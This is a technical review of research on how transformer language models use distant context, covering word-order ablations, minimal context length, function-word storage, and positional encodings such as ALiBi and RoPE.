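Cagnetta and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style and Llama-style models on two collections of text: short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Wikipedia articles. The theory correctly predicted how quickly the loss fell as they added training text. With the most training text, the loss also fell as a power of context length, with an exponent of 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. Doubling a short context therefore lowered the loss by about 20% for the stories and 17% for Wikipedia. They fitted these curves only at short context lengths, where the measurements had settled.

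Scheibner and colleagues saw a similar pattern while training a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its loss with short contexts soon levelled off, but its loss with long contexts kept falling slowly. Khandelwal's LSTMs had at most 2.1 million training tokens, while Llama 3.2 1B had up to 9 trillion. The two also have very different architectures, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra training text helps Llama use more distant context.

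### The value of word order at a distance

All these curves combine two benefits of context. Earlier words show what a text is about, and would to some extent even in random order. Their order adds information about who did what and what is likely to come next. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, tried to measure the benefit of order separately.

Barenholtz used ten collections of text in seven languages: English fiction, news and conversation; TED talks in English, German, French, Turkish and Russian; and literary prose in Japanese and Finnish. He chose 30 tokens in the middle of each of 449 documents as a target. He gave Llama 3.1 8B the 1 to 1,024 tokens immediately before the target, doubling the number each time, and recorded the target's perplexity at each length. He did this once with the context intact and once with the same tokens in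 random order.

When the context grows from c₁ to c₂ tokens, the gain per added token is:

m(d) = (perplexity with c₁ − perplexity with c₂) / (c₂ − c₁), where d = √(c₁c₂)

Barenholtz's measure, P(d), is the gain with intact context minus the gain with shuffled context:

P(d) = m_intact(d) − m_shuffled(d)

Suppose that going from 64 to 128 tokens lowers perplexity from 20 to 18.4 with intact text, and from 30 to 29.68 with shuffled text. The gains per added token are 0.025 and 0.005, so P(d), their difference, is 0.02 at a distance of about 91 tokens. P(d) leaves out the fifth of the gain that appears even with shuffled words, so it measures only the value of having the context in order.

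In all ten collections, P(d) stayed above zero at every distance in the fit and fell roughly as a power of distance:

P(d) ∝ d^−α

The average exponent α was 1.04, close to a simple 1/d law, so a token ten times as far back contributes about a tenth as much. In eight of the ten collections, this power law fitted better than four other types of curve. In Japanese prose and English conversation, P(d) fell slightly faster at long distances. Mistral 7B gave a similar pattern on the texts Barenholtz tested with both models.

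The evidence for a universal law is weaker than this agreement suggests. Each fit uses seven points, between about 11 and 724 tokens back. The exponents range from 0.75 for Turkish talks to 1.31 for French ones, and the Turkish figure comes from only 12 talks. Some of this variation comes from the random shuffling. On a subset of the documents, averaging over 20 shuffles instead of one moved the French exponent from 1.43 to 1.16, while the overall average stayed at 1.04. Three of the six language families Barenholtz counts (Germanic, Romance and Slavic) are branches of one family, Indo-European.

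He also ran the test on sequences of random tokens, which have no long-range structure. The models' perplexity still fell as the context grew, with exponents of about 1.27 for Llama and 1.34 for Mistral, presumably because a longer sample makes it clearer that the text is random. So a smoothly falling perplexity curve does not by itself show that distant words matter. P(d) was close to zero on these sequences, as expected, because shuffled random tokens are still random.

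As another check, Barenholtz applied the method to models trained on DNA and on protein sequences. In DNA, P(d) was about a hundred times weaker than in language and didn't fall steadily. Proteins had long-range structure, but a power law fitted it poorly, and the exponent changed from 1.07 to 0.74 when Barenholtz switched to a larger model. The method therefore doesn't produce the 1/d pattern for every structured sequence.

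### Sentences and their order

Barenholtz also shuffled whole sentences while keeping the words within each one in order. This reduced the benefit of context mostly within the last 100 tokens; beyond that, sentence order made almost no difference. The benefit of keeping sentences whole, compared with shuffling every token, extended much further back and fell with an exponent of only 0.78.

The shuffling in these tests included the nearest words. As the shuffled context grows, the words closest to the target are scattered among more distant words, which may worsen the prediction. P(d) could then be larger than the whole gain from intact text.

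Barenholtz avoided this problem in a more targeted test, which left the nearby text intact and shuffled only the tokens within one distant stretch, such as 128 to 256 tokens back. This still hurt the predictions, but the harm fell faster with distance, with an exponent of about 1.3, and faster still at the far end. So word order within a distant passage matters less than P(d) would suggest. Barenholtz concludes that distant text has its effect as part of the whole ordered context. A model may also need intact nearby text to use distant words, whatever their order.

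Finally, he removed one sentence at a time from 20 pieces of English fiction and 20 English TED talks. This test measures everything a sentence contributes, including its words. Removing a sentence within the last 32 tokens made the predictions worse about 90% of the time. Beyond 500 tokens, the figure was 55–60%. It would be 50% if removing distant sentences only changed perplexity at random, so many of these sentences may contribute nothing.

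The five most useful sentences in a document supplied 30–51% of the total benefit, mainly because they were close to the target. In the talks, a sentence's place in the context made no difference at equal distances. In fiction, the first one or two sentences of the context helped slightly more than their distance would predict, perhaps because they introduced characters who reappeared.

### Adding up many small influences

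Under a 1/d law, each distant token contributes little, but there are many distant tokens. Suppose a token d places back contributes exactly 1/d. The total contribution of the tokens between a and b places back is then approximately:

∫ (1/x) dx from a to b = ln(b/a)

This total is ln 10, or about 2.3, both for tokens 10 to 100 places back and for tokens 100 to 1,000 places back. The first band has 90 tokens that contribute 0.026 each on average, and the second has 900 that contribute 0.0026 each.

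This balance is sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of α, each tenfold band contributes 10^(1−α) times as much as the one before:

| Exponent | Source | Contribution of each tenfold band, relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Turkish talks | 1.78 |
| 1.00 | Exact 1/d law | 1.00 |
| 1.04 | Average, using perplexity | 0.91 |
| 1.18 | Average, using log probability | 0.66 |
| 1.31 | French talks | 0.49 |

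When Barenholtz measured the gains from the same experiment in log probability instead of perplexity, the exponent rose in every collection, and the average went from 1.04 to 1.18. At an exponent of 1.18, each tenfold band contributes about two thirds as much as the one before.

The second figure is probably the better guide, because equal drops in perplexity can be very different gains in nats. A drop from 100 to 90 is a gain of 0.11 nats, while a drop from 20 to 10 is a gain of 0.69. Shuffled text has a much higher perplexity than intact text, so subtracting one drop from the other treats unequal gains as equal. On the log scale, distant text contributes a substantial share of the value of word order, but nearby text contributes more.

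If the value of order per token is proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance in tokens, it falls by 88% between 10 and 80 tokens back. Average attention fell by 70–83% over the same range in the smaller models that Dangal and Shakya studied. The similarity may be a coincidence, because attention weights don't measure the value of order.

### How much context does one prediction need?

An average gain from distant text could come from small improvements to many predictions or large improvements to a few. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, looked at predictions individually. They defined the minimal context length of a prediction as the smallest number of preceding tokens, ℓ, that meets two conditions:

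- Given only the last ℓ tokens, the model's most probable next token is the one that actually comes next.
- The probability of that token is at least 0.2 higher than that of the runner-up.

They used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 7B. The texts included news, Wikipedia articles and stories of about 1,000 tokens, and government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The shortest context they tried was 32 tokens. They masked the earlier part of each text instead of deleting it, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions.

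The last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for 75–80% of the predictions. The pattern was similar across eight languages, mathematical and medical text, computer code, and Llama models of different sizes.

However, the 75–80% is a share of the predictions that the model got right with confidence when it had the full context, not of all tokens. Many of these predictions are likely to be easy, such as the end of a common phrase. If distant text raises the probability of an unexpected word from 0.01 to 0.10, a gain of 2.3 nats, the test still excludes that case when another word remains more probable.

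The test also stops at the first context length that gives the right answer. If a model gives the next word a probability of 0.6 from the last 32 tokens and 0.9 from the full text, the minimal context length is 32, even though the rest of the text raises the word's log-probability by 0.41 nats.

Vakilian and colleagues also used a stricter measure that avoids some of these problems. It looks for the shortest context that gives nearly the same probabilities for all possible next tokens as the full context does. It doesn't depend on which token actually came next. Far fewer predictions met this standard with a short context, as these figures for Llama 3 8B show:

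| Text | Context allowed | Right token, with confidence | Nearly the same probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | Last 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | Last 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | Last 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

A short context is often enough to predict the right word, but in most cases earlier text still changes the probabilities noticeably. How often this happens depends on how large a change counts as noticeable.

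Models may also give distant text too little weight. Vakilian and colleagues compared a model's predictions from the last 32 tokens with its predictions from the full text. Where the predictions differed enough, the researchers increased the probability of tokens that the full text had made more likely. On questions about stories, this raised Llama 3 8B's score for overlap with the correct answers from 24 to 32 out of 100. The answers to such questions are usually somewhere in the story, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary writing.

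### Blocking attention beyond 64 tokens

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, measured what a small transformer loses when its heads can attend only to the nearest 64 positions. Kim applied this limit in every layer of the trained model, without further training. The model had 12 layers and 169 million parameters, 92 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. It was trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text with a context of 4,096 tokens.

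The limit raised the average loss by 0.36 nats per token, from about 2.87 to 3.23, which raised perplexity from about 17.5 to 25. This is a large increase, given that most confident predictions seem to depend little on the text beyond the limit.

This figure may overstate the value of text beyond 64 tokens, because a model trained with the limit would have learned to make better use of nearby text. The limit also hides the first token, which many heads use as an attention sink, so some of the harm may have little to do with lost information. But the figure may also be too low, because information can still move up to 63 positions per layer, so something from about 750 tokens back could in principle reach the prediction through all 12 layers.

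Kim tried other limits only on models of a different design, in which one part of the network stores the context and another part reads it to make predictions. One of these models had as many parameters as the transformer, apart from the conversion tables. Limiting how far back its predicting part could read had these effects:

| Nearest positions available | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
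| 16 | 1.04 |
| 64 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 |

In Kim's results, going from 16 positions to 64 recovers 0.64 nats, from 64 to 256 another 0.31, and from 256 to 1,024 only 0.08. Under a 1/d law, these fourfold steps would give equal gains. But the storing part of Kim's model could still read the whole text, so the nearest positions may already have held information from much earlier ones. Barenholtz removed the earlier text, used far larger models and measured only the value of order. The two results are compatible, but Kim's is a reason not to assume that the 1/d law describes context as a whole.

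Larger models may also need distant positions. Kim repeated the 64-position test on a 327-million-parameter version of the two-part design, again without the conversion tables, and the loss rose by 0.31 to 0.33 nats. He did not repeat the test on a larger ordinary transformer.

### Local predictions and distant gains

Most predictions can depend mainly on nearby text while distant text still lowers the average loss considerably. In this invented example of 100 tokens, the model predicts half of them correctly and with confidence when it has the full text:

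| Tokens | Probability with last 96 tokens | Probability with full text | Gain per token (nats) | Minimal context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 96 or less |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 96 or less |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.98 | More than 96 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | Not counted |

Of the 50 tokens that Vakilian's test would count, 40 (80%) need no more than 96 tokens of context. But text further back still lowers the average loss by 0.23 nats, which reduces perplexity by about a fifth. Ten tokens with large gains account for over 40% of this improvement, and the 50 uncertain tokens, which each gain very little, account for nearly as much.

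Scheibner and colleagues found that, on real text, OLMo 2 1B predicted a larger share of next tokens with near certainty as the context grew. Its uncertainty about the other tokens also fell slowly. The two changes contributed about equally to the drop in average uncertainty.

Some of the large gains plausibly come from repeated words. In Kim's web text, 43% of tokens had not appeared earlier in the document, and 35% had last appeared within the previous 64 tokens. The remaining 22% had last appeared further back, outside the context of a model limited to 64 tokens. Many of these tokens are probably easy to predict anyway, but for a name or a technical term, the earlier occurrence may be the best clue.

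## Which words matter in distant text, and does their order matter?

Distant text might help a model because of the words in it, the order of those words, or both. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, tried to separate these effects by scrambling or removing words from the distant part of the context and measuring how much of its benefit remained. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on WikiText-103, which contains about 103 million words from English Wikipedia. The full benefit was small, since lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered these models' perplexity by about 4%, or 0.04 nats per token.

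### Usable information

A context can contain information that no model can use. O'Connor and Andreas give the example of a text that includes a hashed password, which is one scrambled by a one-way function. In principle, the hash rules out almost every possible password. But no efficient program can recover the password from it, so the hash doesn't help a model predict the password when it appears later in the text.

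Usable information, a measure they took from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, leaves such cases out. It is the amount by which a context X lowers the loss on the next token Y, for the best available model of a given kind:

I(X → Y) = inf E[−log p(Y)] − inf E[−log p(Y | X)]

E is the average over many texts, and inf is the lowest value that any model p of that kind can reach. In practice, researchers train one model without X and another with it, then compare their losses on text that was in neither training set.

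To find out what an alteration destroys, O'Connor and Andreas compared three losses: with the distant text intact (L_full), with the altered version (L_altered), and with no distant text at all (L_none). The ablated information is the share of the benefit that disappears:

A = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

Suppose the loss is 3.04 nats without the distant text, 3.00 with it, and 3.01 with its sentences in random order. The distant text then lowers the loss by 0.04 nats, shuffling raises it by 0.01, and A is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. If A were 100%, the altered text would not lower the loss at all.

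In the main experiments, the altered stretch was 512 tokens long, with up to 512 intact tokens after it. Altering 1,024 tokens instead led to largely the same conclusions. O'Connor and Andreas report results separately for predictions in the first 256 tokens after the altered stretch (the mid-range) and in the next 256 (the long range). The model has less intact text to use in the mid-range, so the altered stretch probably helps more there. A loss of 41% in the mid-range may therefore be larger in nats than a loss of 84% in the long range.

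### Why retrain a model for each alteration?

Khandelwal and colleagues altered the context of LSTMs only at test time. But a model trained on normal text may predict badly after "Pierre Vinken years board director" just because it wasn't trained on text like this, even if the nouns contain all the information it needs. O'Connor and Andreas therefore trained a new model for each alteration, which took about 100 training runs.

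For comparison, they also took a model trained on normal text and altered its context only at test time. Some mild changes to word order, such as shuffling words within groups of three, did fairly little harm at mid-range, with or without retraining. But deleting whole classes of words greatly worsened the predictions of the model that had not trained on such text, even where a retrained model lost little or nothing.

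Altering the text at test time shows how a particular model reacts, while retraining shows what a model could learn to do without. For example, a retrained model can usually guess correctly who bit whom from "dog", "bit" and "postman" in any order. So a small loss after retraining doesn't prove that an ordinary model ignores what the researchers removed.

### Word order

These are the shares of usable information that the retrained models lost:

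| Alteration to the distant text | Mid-range | Long range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffling groups of three words across the whole stretch | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffling groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffling the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffling sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Substituting the 512 tokens that came before it | 55% | 69% |
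| Keeping only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |

Shuffling all the words within each sentence removed 55% of the long-range information, and keeping only nouns removed 20% of the mid-range information. These figures seem to conflict with the paper's abstract, which says that each of these changes removes less than 15% in both ranges. The detailed results support a weaker conclusion, that the order of sentences matters little but the order of words within them still matters hundreds of tokens later.

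The 84% for shuffling all words can be consistent with Khandelwal and colleagues' finding that shuffling distant words barely changed an LSTM's loss, because 84% of 0.04 nats is only about 0.03 nats, which would look like almost no change in the total loss. Barenholtz found that the order of words in a distant stretch matters for Llama 3.1 8B too, but he did not retrain the model, so some of the harm may occur because shuffled text is unfamiliar to it.

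Replacing distant text with earlier text from the same document tests whether the distant text only shows what the document is about. The replacement usually has the same topic and style, yet it provided less than half of the original benefit. Models seem to rely on particular words from the distant text, or particular combinations of them.

### Content words and function words

Deleting every word except the nouns in the mid-range removed 20% of the usable information, and keeping the verbs too reduced the loss to 13%. Keeping only function words, which here include punctuation and numbers, removed far more. Named entities alone were a poor substitute for all the nouns, so ordinary nouns such as "board" and "chairman" must also help.

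The shuffled text contained all of those nouns, but it lost 41% in the mid-range, twice as much as the nouns alone in their original order. This is probably because neighbouring nouns often form names and fixed phrases, such as "Pierre Vinken" or "publishing group". Shuffling breaks these up, while deleting the other words leaves them intact.

O'Connor and Andreas also divided the vocabulary by frequency. In both ranges, keeping only the most common 2% of words gave better predictions than keeping only the rest. But the common words made up 80% of the text, so this doesn't show that a common word is more useful than a rare one.

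In the long range, the models predicted better from content words alone than from the complete text. Deleting words can't add information, so the cause must lie in the training. The models' perplexity was about 11% worse on new text than on their training text, a sign of overfitting (learning accidental details of the training text). O'Connor and Andreas suspect that removing function words from the context left the models less to overfit.

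To test whether more content words would help further, they filled the space left by the deleted words with nouns and verbs from earlier in the document. Usable information rose by 0.2% in the mid-range and fell by 0.6% in the long range. This is weak support for the overfitting explanation, since text that far back may have had little to add.

Overfitting also makes the other long-range figures harder to interpret. If deleting function words raised the loss by 0.01 nats by removing useful information but lowered it by 0.015 nats by reducing overfitting, the predictions would improve and the words would seem useless. Models that train on trillions of tokens have much less opportunity to overfit, so the same experiment might well show that distant function words are of some use to them.

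### Tests on larger models

More recent experiments use larger models but alter the text only at test time. They also tend to measure correct answers rather than loss. The closest parallel on word order is by Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, who studied models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One model wrote out its reasoning on a multiple-choice question. Wang and Wei then altered this reasoning and gave it to a model that had to choose the answer. One pairing of models produced these results over 1,500 trials:

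| Reasoning supplied | Correct answers | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.2% | 0% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% | 2% |
| Groups of three words in random order | 78.3% | 17% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% | 43% |
| None | 49.9% | 100% |

As in O'Connor and Andreas's 2021 results, sentence order matters least, and keeping short runs of words together preserves much of what a full shuffle destroys. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, which also agrees with those results. Removing explicit statements of the answer made little or no difference.

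But a written-out argument is unusually easy to use when its words are shuffled, because it focuses on the considerations that favour one answer. When Wang and Wei shuffled the question instead, the model needed much longer runs of intact words. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports an even more extreme case, in which models including OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-120B were given reasoning with its words in random order and still solved 62–90% of problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Shuffling tokens, which breaks up words, cut this to 1–3%. A version of OLMo without instruction training handled shuffled words about as well as the instruction-trained version, so this tolerance probably comes from ordinary next-token training. However, AIME answers are whole numbers, and the shuffled reasoning probably still contained the right one, so the models may only have had to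 pick it out.

Deleting function words does more harm in these newer tests than in the retrained models. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested four open models of up to 8 billion parameters on BABILong-4k, which scatters a few facts through up to 4,000 tokens of book text. Deleting common function words lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, but was 38.9% when only articles were deleted. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that deleting "the" hardly matters, though deleting "a" does. It also reports that deletions do more harm in long contexts.

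One comparison by Razzhigaev and colleagues suggests that lost information doesn't fully explain the harm from deleting function words and punctuation. They also had GPT-4o delete only those it judged unnecessary. In Mistral 7B, this lowered accuracy on BABILong-4k from 37.3% to 31.2%, about as much as deleting all of them (31.4%). If the harm came only from missing information, the selective deletion should have done less harm. It did less in the two Llama models, so part of the effect may depend on how a particular model handles unusual text.

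Even recent commercial models need function words in a question. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shortened versions of short questions. Accuracy fell when they removed words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, and fell further when they kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, or only nouns and numbers. For GPT-5.4, removing the function words shortened the input by only 15 tokens and lengthened answers by an average of 18. These results are compatible with those of O'Connor and Andreas, because a model has to interpret a question exactly. It must distinguish "flights to Paris" from "flights from Paris" to answer correctly, but 500 tokens later the word "Paris" may be the only part that helps.

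### What the model stores at a function word

Deleting a word also removes whatever the model would have stored in the residual stream at that word's position. In "The river rose until the bank gave way.", the full stop only marks the end of the sentence, but the residual stream at its position may also contain a summary of the flood. Later tokens could use that summary without attending to "river" or "bank".

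Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) proposed the function-token hypothesis in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*. It holds that function tokens activate the information from the context that is most useful for predicting what comes next. They define function tokens as the 122 most common tokens, which make up 40% of a large collection of web text. The list includes punctuation marks and line breaks as well as function words.

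Their training results suggest why a model might work this way. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 627 billion tokens, the average loss depended on the types of the current and next tokens:

| Current token | Next is a function token | Next is a content token |
|---|---|---|
| Function token | 1.87 nats | 4.27 nats |
| Content token | 1.64 nats | 3.08 nats |

A content token is hardest to predict when it follows a function token. "York" is a good guess after "New", but "the" alone gives little idea of the next noun. The rest of the context can therefore help the model most when it predicts the word after "the".

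Zhang and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits each residual-stream vector into a few active "features", many with a recognisable meaning. In a middle layer, the ten most common tokens together activated 76% of all the features that appeared in about 5 million tokens of text. But a feature counted even if one of these tokens activated it only once, and common tokens have far more chances to do so than rare ones, so the high figure would be unsurprising even if function words had no special role.

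In another test, they changed the features at the last token of a prompt, a line break. Asked where Mount Fuji is, the model normally answered "Japan". Activating a "Speak Chinese" feature made it give the same answer in Chinese, and a "Russia" feature made it answer "Russia". This shows that the features affect the answer, but not that function tokens are special, because the model predicts its first word from the vector at the last token, whatever that token is.

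Other studies give more direct evidence that models store context at function words. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a copy of a model to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. Reconstruction worked best at determiners and punctuation marks, and worst at nouns, across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. However, the original model doesn't necessarily use the information that a trained network can recover.

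*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests whether models use the vectors stored at particular positions by setting those vectors to zero. In GPT-2's later layers, the model could still answer questions when almost all vectors except those at full stops and question marks were erased, and it failed when only those were erased. The results for a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model were much less clear. In Gemma, the punctuation vectors were sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three. Question marks also complicate the test because they often come right before the answer, where the model makes its prediction.

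Content words can also store context. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, cite one study that found a summary of the preceding sentence at the full stop, and another that found information about a person or thing concentrated at the last token of the name. So whether a token ends a phrase or sentence may matter more than whether it is a function word.

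This would help reconcile the storage results with those of O'Connor and Andreas. A model trained without distant function words can learn to store the same information at nouns and verbs, while a model trained on normal text may have learned to store some of it at full stops and articles. Deleting these at test time would then remove storage the model relies on. Dangal and Shakya's mixed results from replacing prepositions suggest that this dependence varies between models.

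However, the loss of stored information can't explain all the harm from deletion. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments on grammar, deleting function words did more damage than keeping them but blocking all attention to and from them. Blocking attention already prevents other tokens from using anything stored there, so the extra damage must come from something else that deletion changes, most likely the positions of the remaining words.

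## How does attention tell near tokens from far ones?

Deleting words moves the remaining ones closer together, which can affect a model only if it has information about token positions. The attention formula doesn't include distance, and a weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Without position information, the first layer's attention output at "bank" would therefore be identical for "The river rose until the bank" and "The rose river until the bank".

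The causal mask provides some information about order because it determines how many tokens each position can attend to. Suppose a head spreads its attention equally over all available tokens, and one entry of the value vector is 1 for the first token and 0 for every other token. At position i, that entry of the output is 1/i, which is 0.5 at the second token, 0.1 at the tenth and 0.001 at the thousandth. Later layers could use this number to estimate position. Neighboring positions soon become hard to distinguish, though, since the outputs at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about a millionth.

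The mask also makes the vectors depend on word order. In "The river rose", the vector at "rose" can take in information from "river", but if the two words swap places, it can't. A head in the second layer can detect this difference.

Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with no positional encoding could recover every position from the mask. They doubt the proof's practical value because it relies on a theorem about what neural networks can approximate in principle. Models without a positional encoding do work, but less well. When they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on Wikipedia, perplexity was 4.86 without a positional encoding and 4.46 with RoPE, the most common one.

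### Learned position vectors

The simplest positional encoding adds a vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer. The original transformer used fixed patterns of sines and cosines. GPT-2 learns its position vectors in training, one for each of the 1,024 positions in its context. If x is a token's vector and p its position vector, a first-layer score (leaving out the scaling steps) has four parts:

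(xᵢ + pᵢ)W_Q · (xⱼ + pⱼ)W_K = xᵢW_Q · xⱼW_K + xᵢW_Q · pⱼW_K + pᵢW_Q · xⱼW_K + pᵢW_Q · pⱼW_K

The first part compares only the tokens' content, and the last compares only their positions. If training makes the last part dominate, the result is a positional head, which attends to tokens based on their position, regardless of their content.

A common example is the previous-token head, which attends mostly to the token just before the current one. Kevin Wang and colleagues described such heads in GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". At "went", previous-token heads copy in information about "John". Later heads use this information to detect the repetition when "John" appears again, so heads that attend by position, regardless of meaning, can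 help the model keep track of the people in a sentence.

Learned position vectors cover only a fixed number of positions. GPT-2, for example, has none for position 1,025. For this reason, *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) describes conventional position vectors as tied to particular lengths. Learned vectors also represent positions by their distance from the start of the text, so the model has to learn separately that position 8 follows position 7 and that 508 follows 507. Vectors built from sines and cosines can be computed for any position, but *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models that used them did poorly on texts longer than those in training.

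### A penalty for distance

Press, Smith and Lewis proposed a more direct method in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021). ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", leaves the token vectors alone and subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d − m(i − j)

The slope m is fixed for each head. A slope of 0.5 changes the "river bank" example as follows:

| Token | Distance from "bank" | Original score | Penalty | New score | Original weight | New weight |
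|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| rose | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| the (second) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

"River" still gets the most attention, but "the" now gets as much as "rose", only because it is closer. With this slope, a token 100 places back would need a score 49.5 higher than the previous token's to get the same weight, so the head rarely attends that far back. ALiBi therefore gives each head a different slope, from 1/2 down to 1/256 in a layer of eight heads. With the smallest slope, the penalty for a token 1,000 places back is only 3.9.

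ALiBi's distance penalty can make a head favour nearby tokens, but it can't by itself pick out a token at a particular distance, such as three places back. The score would have to rise up to that distance and then fall.

### Rotating queries and keys

RoPE lets attention tell near tokens from far ones. It has become the standard positional encoding in open language models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by a fixed angle for every position in the text.

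Consider one pair. The query's arrow has length |q| and angle φ_q, and the key's arrow has length |k| and angle φ_k. RoPE turns the query's arrow by iω, where i is the query's position and ω is the pair's rate of rotation, and turns the key's arrow by jω. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair contributes:

|q||k| cos((φ_q + iω) − (φ_k + jω)) = |q||k| cos(φ_q − φ_k + (i − j)ω)

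The positions appear only as the difference i − j. If the same sentence came 1,000 tokens later, both arrows would turn by the same extra amount, and the angle between them would not change. A head's full score is the sum over all its pairs, where φₙ is the angle between the two arrows of pair n before any rotation:

sᵢⱼ = (1/√d) Σ |qₙ||kₙ| cos(φₙ + (i − j)ωₙ), with the sum running over n from 0 to d/2 − 1

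Each pair has its own rate, or frequency:

ωₙ = B^(−2n/d)

B is the base, originally 10,000. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, so it completes a full turn (about 6.28 radians) about every six tokens. The slowest turns by roughly 1/B radians per token. RoPE does not rotate the values, so it affects where a head attends but not directly what it copies.

If the two arrows of a pair point the same way before rotation, the cosine changes with distance like this:

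| Distance in tokens | 1 radian per token | 0.01 radians per token | 0.0001 radians per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The fast pair separates neighbouring tokens clearly, but its cosine is higher at a distance of 100 tokens than at a distance of one, so it can't distinguish near tokens from far ones. The slow pair changes too little from one token to the next to separate neighbours, but it gives nearly the same result for a matching key anywhere in the last thousand tokens.

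In real models the rates differ even more. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000 and has 64 pairs in each head. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that over 32,768 tokens the fastest pair turns more than 5,000 times and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. By the same formula, 22 of the 64 pairs make less than one full turn over that distance.

### Does RoPE make attention fade with distance?

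RoFormer, the paper that introduced RoPE, presented it partly as a way to make attention decay with distance. Its argument assumes that the query and key point the same way in every pair of dimensions. The cosines are then all 1 at distance zero, and their sum drops as the distance grows because the pairs rotate at different rates.

Barbero and colleagues showed that this decay depends on the assumption. If the key's arrow in every pair starts four steps of rotation ahead of the query's, the arrows line up at a distance of four tokens, and the score is highest there. The same construction works for any query and any distance, so the score can rise with distance. If the entries of queries and keys are instead independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the average score is zero at every distance, so it doesn't decay.

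*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a weaker form of decay. Under its assumptions about queries and keys, the margin by which RoPE scores keys similar to the query above random keys shrinks with distance. This affects content matching in particular and is one reason developers raise the base for longer contexts.

RoPE therefore does not force every head to show the fall in attention and influence with distance reported earlier. Much of that fall presumably comes from training, since nearby words usually help more with prediction. In support of this view, *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* finds that the RoPE frequencies a model uses depend partly on the distances over which its training text contains useful information.

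### How Gemma attends to the previous token

Barbero and colleagues examined which frequencies Gemma 7B uses. A pair's contribution to a score can't exceed the product of its two arrows' lengths, so they measured these lengths for all 128 pairs and averaged them over ten Shakespeare quotations. The slow pairs had by far the longest arrows in every layer. The fast pairs stood out mainly in the first and last layers. Chinese and Italian text, Python code and arithmetic produced similar patterns, and so did Llama 3.1 8B. The values, which RoPE doesn't rotate, had no such pattern.

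In the first layer, two of the 16 heads relied heavily on the fast pairs. One attended to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever the tokens were. The previous-token head comes close to a simple construction. Give every token the same query and the same key, with the key's arrow one step of rotation ahead of the query's. The arrows line up exactly at a distance of one, and a pair that turns by 1 radian per token has these cosines:

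| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.96 |

One pair isn't enough because by distance 7 the arrow has made nearly a full turn, so that token would get almost as much attention as the previous one. Gemma's next pair turns by about 0.93 radians per token, and its cosine at distance 7 is only 0.76. With many such pairs, only the previous token lines up in all of them. Longer arrows widen the gaps between scores, which can concentrate attention on the previous token as much as necessary.

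The measured scores fit this account. In one short text, the previous token scored between 14 and 35, while the current token scored between −1 and 5. The gap was always more than 10, which gives the previous token over 20,000 times the weight of the current one.

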